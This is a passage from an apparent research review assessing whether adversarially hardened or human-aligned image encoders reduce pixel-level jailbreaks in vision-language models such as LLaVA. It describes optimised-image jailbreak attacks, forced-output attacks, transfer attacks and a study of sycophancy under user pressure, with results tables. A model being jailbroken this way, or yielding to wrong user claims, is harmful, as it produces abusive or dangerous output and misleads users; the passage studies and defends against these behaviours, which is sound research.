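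We should be cautious about the high correlations too. Even if none of the 106 benchmarks were related to robustness, the highest correlation across 118 independent models would probably be around 0.23 by chance. Many of the real models are variants of each other, which makes chance correlations larger.

A more serious problem is that Hoak and colleagues did not control for how each model was trained. A few adversarially trained models could create a strong correlation on their own. Suppose that 10 of 118 models are adversarially trained, and that they average 67% on a test of shape bias and 50% accuracy under attack. The other 108 average 25% and 5%. Within each group, both scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and are unrelated to each other. With $p = 10/118$, the correlation across all the models is

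$$r = \frac{p(1-p)\times 42 \times 45}{\sqrt{10^2 + p(1-p)\,42^2}\;\sqrt{10^2 + p(1-p)\,45^2}} \approx 0.59$$

where 42 and 45 are the differences between the groups' averages. Here, picking a more shape-biased model from among the ordinary ones would bring no extra robustness at all.

The budgets were also very small, because Hoak and colleagues chose them to spread out the models' scores instead of letting them all fall to zero. The jailbreak attacks that Weng and colleagues tested allowed changes at least 16 times as large as the biggest budget, so a model that ranks well at 1/255 may have no useful robustness at 16/255.

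### Does alignment produce robustness, or the other way round?

Correlations like these could arise if human alignment makes models robust, if robustness makes them more human-like, or if something else produces both. Croce and colleagues provide the best evidence on this because they changed the same encoder's training in each of two ways and measured both human alignment and robustness.

The results give little support to the idea that alignment produces robustness. After tuning on human choices, the original CLIP agreed with people about as much as the hardened and tuned versions did, but it had no measurable robustness on the same task. DreamSim was almost as fragile. Human tuning improved robustness on NIGHTS only after hardening, and it sometimes made the hardened encoders easier to attack on other tasks.

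Training on brain recordings has done slightly better. The mouse-guided classifier and Dapello and colleagues' later networks both gained some robustness, though much of the classifier's gain did not depend on correct mouse data. Neural responses may contain information about stability that is missing from people's choices between ordinary pictures. But these gains are small compared with those from adversarial training, and they don't show that every method of making a model more human-like will help.

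The evidence that robustness produces alignment is stronger, at least for judgements of how alike two images look. Croce and colleagues trained six encoders to resist perturbations, and all six then matched people's judgements more closely on NIGHTS. FARE's gain could only have come from training on perturbations. But the gain did not extend to THINGS, and Reznik and colleagues did not find that more robust classifiers better matched people's judgements of images very unlike photographs.

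The experiments show that adversarial training produces both robustness and closer agreement, but they don't show that one leads to the other. Training against very weak perturbations might produce most of the agreement with little of the robustness. In Zhang and Zhu's experiments, it produced most of the gain in accuracy on stylised images with little of the robustness. Croce and colleagues trained all their encoders at 4/255, so their results can't rule this out.

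More data and better general training could also be a common cause of some correlations. Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that training on a larger version of ImageNet first, or learning from another model, seemed to raise both human alignment and the ability to learn from a few examples. This may also explain some of the link with accuracy on naturally difficult photographs, but it does not explain robustness to optimised perturbations well. The CLIP encoders that Croce and colleagues tested had learned from about two billion captioned images, yet before hardening, perturbations of 4/255 reversed almost all of their choices.

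## Do hardened encoders lower jailbreak rates?

To test whether a more stable encoder prevents jailbreaks, researchers have to put it into a VLM and attack the whole system. Several groups have done this with encoders hardened by adversarial training. Their results also matter for human-aligned encoders, because both approaches depend on the embedding barely changing under small perturbations.

### Forty harmful prompts

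Schlarmann and colleagues replaced the CLIP encoder in LLaVA-1.5 with one hardened by either FARE or TeCoA and left the rest of the model unchanged. Both hardened encoders were trained on perturbations of up to 4/255.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested each version of LLaVA with Qi and Henderson's jailbreak attack, which optimises a single image to make the model more likely to produce a small collection of abusive sentences. They ran the attack separately on each version, with access to its weights, and submitted the resulting image with 40 harmful prompts. The table shows how many of the prompts got a harmful answer.

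| Perturbation budget | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 16/255 | 24 | 15 | 14 |
| 32/255 | 28 | 16 | 14 |
| 64/255 | 36 | 23 | 23 |

LLaVA gave harmful answers to 12 of the 40 prompts even with an unaltered image, and neither hardened encoder reduced that number. Perturbing the image by up to 32/255 raised the count from this starting point by 16 prompts with CLIP, 3 with FARE and none with TeCoA. FARE prevented about four-fifths of the rise, even though this limit was eight times as large as the one used in its training. At 64/255, the rise was 24 prompts with CLIP, 10 with FARE and 9 with TeCoA, so hardening still helped but prevented only about three-fifths of the rise.

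FARE's effect also varied with the type of request. At 64/255, harmful answers to the 13 prompts about crime rose from 1 to 9 with CLIP but only from 1 to 2 with FARE. For the 11 prompts that asked for attacks on people's identity, they rose from 4 to 11 with CLIP and from 3 to 9 with FARE. These identity prompts are the closest in subject to the abusive sentences used to make the image. Hardening may therefore be better at stopping an attack from spreading to unrelated requests than at stopping it on its own subject, though the numbers are too small to be sure.

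Forty prompts is a small sample. If the four counts behind the comparison at 32/255 came from independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two increases would be about 1 to 25 prompts. Using the same prompts each time should make the real uncertainty smaller than that. But each version of LLaVA had only one optimised image at each budget, and another run of the attack might have found a stronger or weaker one.

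Schlarmann and colleagues call the test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness. One reason to take this seriously is that much smaller perturbations still made the hardened model misperceive images. At 4/255, accuracy on the VQAv2 questions fell from 68.3% to 30.5% with the FARE encoder. An attacker could evidently still move the embedding a long way at 4/255, yet the jailbreak succeeded on only three more prompts at 32/255.

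Jailbreaking may require a more specific shift in the embedding than misperception does. But the jailbreak attack was also less tailored to its targets. It used one image for all 40 prompts and optimised it on other text, while the misperception attack made a new perturbation for each photograph and question. An attacker who wanted help with one crime could optimise an image for that request alone, and this test doesn't show how well a hardened encoder would resist such an image.

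### Making the model produce a chosen sentence

Schlarmann and colleagues had clearer results with attacks that try to make LLaVA produce an exact sentence. They tried six target texts, including a false claim about vaccines and advice to sell stocks, on 25 photographs each. With the original CLIP, all 150 attempts succeeded at both 2/255 and 4/255, while none succeeded with the FARE encoder trained at 4/255. With only 150 attempts, the true success rate for FARE could be as high as about 2%, but the drop is still very large.

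The attack was also fairly strong, with 10,000 optimisation steps per image. Schlarmann and colleagues found that it succeeded much less often with 500 steps, so a shorter test would have made the unhardened model look safer than it was.

The protection weakens when perturbations exceed the training budget. *Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the same six sentences, ten photographs for each and 5,000 steps. At 4/255, the attack again never succeeded against FARE. At 16/255, it succeeded 65% of the time against FARE and 27% against TeCoA.

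Two teams got different results at 8/255. Wang and colleagues succeeded against FARE at most 10% of the time on five of the six sentences. Malik and colleagues used 10,000 steps and found that such attacks largely succeeded. The number of steps may not fully explain the difference, because Malik and colleagues had also retrained FARE for larger images, which gives the attacker more pixels to change.

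These rates don't translate directly into jailbreak rates. A jailbreak is easier in one way, because any of countless harmful answers will do, whereas this attack fails if the model gets a single word wrong. It is harder in another way, because safety training works against harmful answers but not against a sentence about the stock market. Nor does a failed attack mean that the model saw the picture correctly. While the attacks at 4/255 were failing against FARE, the average score of its captions was 80, compared with 107 on ordinary photographs. (The score, called CIDEr, measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, and it can exceed 100.)

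Wang and colleagues also noticed that when they optimised images against their own, more robust models at 16/255, the perturbations seemed to contain parts of the target sentence as visible writing, even though they had not instructed the attack to produce text. Drawing the words had apparently become one of the more effective ways to change the model's output. Similarly, attacks on Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence produced recognisable objects.

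A moderator might notice such writing. But the attack then works much like a visible-content jailbreak, which a more human-like encoder would not stop.

### What hardening costs

Hardened encoders make LLaVA perform worse on unaltered images. The table shows Schlarmann and colleagues' results, with both hardened encoders trained at 4/255.

| Task | CLIP | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing photographs (CIDEr) | 115.5 | 102.4 | 88.3 |
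| Answering questions about photographs | 74.5% | 68.3% | 63.2% |
| Answering questions about text in images | 37.1% | 27.6% | 20.7% |
| Answering science questions | 64.5% | 62.3% | 59.9% |
| Saying whether an object is present (F1 score) | 84.5 | 76.3 | 72.2 |

The last row measures hallucination, where the model reports objects that aren't there, using an F1 score that also falls when the model misses real ones. Reading accuracy drops most relative to CLIP, probably because letters depend on fine detail that adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore. A FARE encoder trained at 2/255 loses less on every task but protects a little less at 4/255.

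TeCoA reduces LLaVA's performance more than FARE does, partly because TeCoA compares embeddings only by angle, so training can change their length without penalty. LLaVA's connecting layer uses the whole vector, including its length, and its weights were fitted to the original lengths.

Hardening can also make a VLM less stable under ordinary changes to an image. Malik and colleagues found that increasing artificial fog in photographs from the lightest to the heaviest level lowered caption scores by 14% with CLIP and by 84% with FARE. Low contrast and blur also hurt FARE more than CLIP, while JPEG compression hurt it slightly less. Geirhos and colleagues had found a similar weakness in adversarially trained classifiers.

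Much of this loss of accuracy seems to come from hardening an existing encoder quickly on a narrow set of photographs. FARE needs about 0.2% of the computation that went into training CLIP. Wang and colleagues instead trained an encoder on perturbed images from the start, using more than five billion samples of captioned web images. LLaVA with this encoder answered 74.8% of questions about unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% with CLIP and 66.4% with FARE. Under perturbations of 8/255, it answered 41.1% correctly with the new encoder, 0% with CLIP and 20.7% with FARE.

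Their encoder is larger than the CLIP encoder they compared it with, which probably accounts for some of the gain. Malik and colleagues made a fairer comparison by using an adversarially pre-trained encoder the same size as LLaVA's CLIP. With it, accuracy on unaltered images averaged 51.9% over four sets of questions, compared with 54.6% for CLIP and 48.5% for FARE. Its hallucination score was also much closer to CLIP's than FARE's was. So a developer willing to pay for the training can harden an encoder and avoid most of the performance loss seen with FARE.

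### A larger jailbreak test

Malik and colleagues also ran the largest jailbreak test of hardened encoders among these studies. They gave Qi and Henderson's attack full access to each model and used about 1,200 prompts meant to draw out toxic language. An automatic classifier counted the toxic answers.

The comparison included CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP, another encoder hardened without class labels. It also included two versions of LLaVA with the adversarially pre-trained encoder. One had LLaVA's usual training, and the other also had adversarial training of the connecting layer and the language model, with the encoder frozen.

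| Encoder in LLaVA | Toxic answers at 16/255 | At 64/255 | At 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP | 238 | 422 | 454 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | 217 | 272 | 271 |
| Adversarially pre-trained, rest of the model also hardened | 196 | 252 | 261 |

When an attack could change each pixel value by up to 16/255 of its range, every hardened encoder more than halved the number of toxic answers. FARE still did well at 64/255, but at 128/255 it led to more toxic answers than the unhardened model gave. With the adversarially pre-trained encoder, the model gave about half as many toxic answers as with CLIP, even at 128/255.

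Malik and colleagues report no counts for unaltered images, so we can't tell how many of these answers the perturbation caused. The most hardened model might have given most of its 261 toxic answers without the perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues do report a count for unaltered images, and in their test the perturbation caused only 3 of the 16 harmful answers that LLaVA gave with FARE at 32/255.

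The attack was also far from the strongest possible. CLIP's count fell from 573 to 503 when the budget rose from 16/255 to 64/255, but the larger budget permits every image the smaller one does, so the best possible attack could not have done worse. At 64/255, the attack therefore fell at least 70 prompts short of the worst case on CLIP, the easiest target in the table. It may have fallen further short on the hardened encoders, whose responses are harder to optimise against.

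Captioning scores can depend heavily on the strength of the attack. LLaVA with FARE kept an average score of 39.0 under a single run of a standard attack at 8/255. When Malik and colleagues used several reference captions and attacked the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, the score fell to 13.0. The same change lowered the score for the adversarially pre-trained encoder from 64.1 to 41.6. They didn't run a comparable series of attacks for jailbreaks.

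The prompts and the classifier both concern toxic language, meaning abusive, obscene or threatening text, rather than help with something dangerous. A model could avoid toxic language and still explain how to commit a crime.

### Can the rest of the model make up for a fragile encoder?

A perturbation affects the answer through the encoder, the connecting layer and the language model, so developers could try to train the last two to tolerate changes in the embedding. This would reduce $K$, the sensitivity of the answer to the embedding in the earlier bound, without changing the encoder.

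When Malik and colleagues tried this on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model got worse at everything. Its average captioning score fell from 100.3 to 54.8 on unaltered images and was zero under their strongest attack. Wang and colleagues report that their attempt on a model with ordinary CLIP also failed completely. The same kind of training helped in both studies when the encoder had been adversarially pre-trained. In Malik and colleagues' jailbreak test, it removed 4 to 10% of the remaining toxic answers.

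This supports the idea that the encoder is the right place to start. The reason may be that the perturbed embeddings from ordinary CLIP contain too little reliable information about the picture. Malik and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the visual tokens of an attacked image and those of the original, where 1 means they point in the same direction. It was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with their most hardened model. To caption attacked images correctly at 0.53, a language model has to learn to ignore much of the encoder's output, and it may then also ignore useful information from ordinary images.

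Adding a robust encoder alongside a fragile one doesn't work either. Some VLMs use two encoders, so a developer might keep CLIP for detail and add a hardened encoder for safety. On COCO photographs attacked at 4/255, the robust encoder AdvXL-G had a captioning score of 93.2 on its own. Adding CLIP reduced the score to 18.1, close to the 12.4 for CLIP alone, because an attacker needs only one route into the language model. The same would presumably apply to a human-aligned encoder paired with an ordinary one.

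### Other ways of training the encoder

Two newer methods improve on FARE, but the evidence for them here concerns misperception. AdPO, which Liu, Gui and others proposed in 2025, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one output over another. The encoder learns to support the correct output for an unaltered image and to reject the output an attack produces. Malik and colleagues found that AdPO did better than FARE at captioning and answering questions, with and without an attack, but both had similarly limited robustness under strong attacks. They didn't compare the two on jailbreaks.

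In *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine FARE's training signal with one that pulls the perturbed image's embedding towards the image's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption. Under white-box perturbations of 4/255, LLaVA with the resulting encoder answered 24.5% of questions correctly, compared with 23.6% with FARE and 0.4% with ordinary CLIP. On unaltered images, it was slightly less accurate than with FARE. Their main experiments cover classification, captioning and question answering, so they don't show whether such a small gain would affect refusals.

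*Double Visual Defense* has the same gap. Its main tests measure whether attacks can make a model misperceive images or output fixed sentences, and how well the model handles ordinary images. They don't measure compliance with harmful requests. Malik and colleagues ran a jailbreak test on an encoder with similar adversarial pre-training, so their results for that encoder are probably a fair guide to how the *Double Visual Defense* models would do.

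### Attacks made on a different model

In *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, Hossain and Imteaj (2024) tested jailbreaks on Sim-CLIP+, an extension of Sim-CLIP. Its training maximises the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each image and its perturbed version. In one test, they optimised an image on MiniGPT-4 with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and gave it to LLaVA with 25 harmful instructions. The smaller version of LLaVA complied 34% of the time with CLIP, 24% with FARE and 19% with Sim-CLIP+.

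The attacker in this test never optimised anything on the hardened encoder. In a second test, Hossain and Imteaj made the attack images on the larger LLaVA model, and they don't report attacking the hardened versions directly either. At a perturbation budget of 128/255, Sim-CLIP+ lowered the smaller LLaVA's share of toxic answers from 65% to 42%, about a third. Malik and colleagues attacked the original Sim-CLIP directly, and at the same budget it reduced toxic answers by only 16%. The comparison is rough because the prompts and classifiers differ, but one would expect a direct attack to do more damage.

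Some of the figures also need checking. For the larger LLaVA with CLIP at 16/255, 43% of answers supposedly had at least one kind of toxicity, but 48% had one particular kind, which is impossible. Hossain and Imteaj write that their training works partly by "effectively obfuscating gradients". They may mean this loosely, but given what Athalye and colleagues found, the phrase is a reason to test the defence with an attack designed for it.

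Malik and colleagues' captioning results show that testing a model only with attacks made on another model can make it look far more robust than it is. When they made perturbations of 8/255 on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP and tried them on LLaVA with FARE, the captioning score was 114, almost the same as on unaltered images. When they made the perturbations on the FARE model itself, the score was 19.

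Hossain and Imteaj also tried Hades, which combines text and other visible content with an optimised perturbation. For requests about violence, Sim-CLIP+ lowered Hades's success rate on the smaller LLaVA from 96% to 72%. The perturbation may have become less effective, but the model may also have complied less often because it couldn't read some of the requests, since hardened encoders score worse on reading.

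### Image jailbreaks rarely transfer

Jailbreak images made on one VLM often fail on another, even when neither model is hardened. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues studied more than 40 open models with different encoders, language models and training. They optimised images to make models more likely to give answers that were both harmful and useful across many requests, then had Claude 3 Opus rate the answers.

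An image optimised to jailbreak one model always worked on that model, usually within 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training. It had little or no effect on other models, even ones with the same encoder or the same language model. An image optimised against eight models at once took about the same number of steps and jailbroke all eight, but it still failed on models outside the group.

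Schaeffer and colleagues found that image jailbreaks transferred only partially, and only between very similar models. They began with several VLMs that shared an encoder, a language model and an initial connecting layer. When the target was trained on all of the attacked model's data plus some extra, the rating for harmful and useful answers rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the attacked model itself. An image also lost most of its effect on later training checkpoints of the same model.

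One difference in training prevented transfer altogether. Some of the VLMs were trained in two stages, first the connecting layer alone and then that layer together with the language model, while others skipped the first stage. Images made on models without the first stage did not work on the model that had it, even when Schaeffer and colleagues simultaneously attacked eight models very similar to the target. Against the other targets, this method worked very well. The researchers largely failed to find transferable image jailbreaks, but they stress that they don't claim such jailbreaks are impossible. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the VLMs of 2026.

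Images that cause misperception behave differently from jailbreak images. Schlarmann and colleagues used OpenFlamingo to make perturbed images. OpenFlamingo has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model and a different way of connecting the two. These images lowered LLaVA's captioning score to 25.5 with CLIP, but the score stayed at 108.8 when FARE replaced CLIP. So a perturbation that spoils the embedding harms any model that relies on that encoder, whereas a jailbreak also seems to depend on how the language model responds to the embedding.

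Schaeffer and colleagues compared each optimised image with its unoptimised starting point. Weng and colleagues measured transfer rates without such a baseline, which may partly explain why their rates look so much higher.

The failure of jailbreaks to transfer also makes old jailbreak images a poor test of a new encoder. If an image fails on nearly every model except the one it was made on, replacing CLIP with almost any other encoder should defeat it, even if the new encoder has no robustness at all. Only attacks made against the new model can show whether the encoder protects it.

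The results are fairly reassuring for a company that builds a service on an open model, because further training of its own copy should make jailbreak images made using the public version less effective. This is not a reliable defence, though. Attackers who can produce several close relatives of the company's model may make images that transfer well, and they can test those images on the service.

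### Brain-like encoders in whole models

The closest test of human alignment in VLMs, *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1–V3* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026), studied sycophancy rather than jailbreaking. Sycophancy here means abandoning a correct answer because the user insists on a wrong one, for example by denying that an object in the picture exists. The paper tested each of 12 open VLMs on 6,400 two-turn conversations of this kind, with pressure at ten levels of difficulty.

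They also measured how brain-like each model's encoder was. Eight people had looked at photographs of natural scenes in a brain scanner, and a regression predicted the activity in six regions of each person's visual cortex from the encoder's features. Encoders scored higher when these predictions were more accurate.

Overall, models with more brain-like encoders were not significantly less sycophantic (r = −0.255, p = 0.42). The correlation was stronger for the early visual cortex (V1 to V3), at −0.441. Shah and colleagues treat this link as reliable because a confidence interval computed by resampling the models, from −0.740 to −0.031, excluded zero. The correlation also stayed negative whichever model they left out.

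Twelve models is very few for such a claim. The standard test for a correlation uses

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

and with r = −0.441 and n = 12 it gives t = −1.55 and a p-value of about 0.15. The same test gives their 0.42 for the overall correlation. They also checked each of the six brain regions against each of five types of pressure, and one of the 30 correlations was significant, with p = 0.04. Chance alone would produce one or two such results on average.

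Even a solid correlation would be weak evidence about pixel-level jailbreaks, because the pressure was entirely verbal and nobody altered the images. The encoder produces the same embedding before and after the user objects, so only the weight the language model gives to the picture varies. The 12 models also differ in size, language model and training, any of which could affect sycophancy. Shah and colleagues write that earlier research had not examined whether brain-like vision helps a VLM resist adversarial manipulation.

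None of these groups put an encoder tuned on human judgements into a VLM and tried to jailbreak it with altered pixels. Croce and colleagues' attacks on their tuned CLIP suggest such an encoder would give little protection without hardening. It would also be harder to install than FARE. Tuning on human judgements usually compares embeddings by angle, as TeCoA does, so it can change them in ways that LLaVA's connecting layer wasn't trained to handle. Developers would probably have to retrain that layer, and retraining alone may defeat jailbreak images made on the old model, however human-like the new encoder is.
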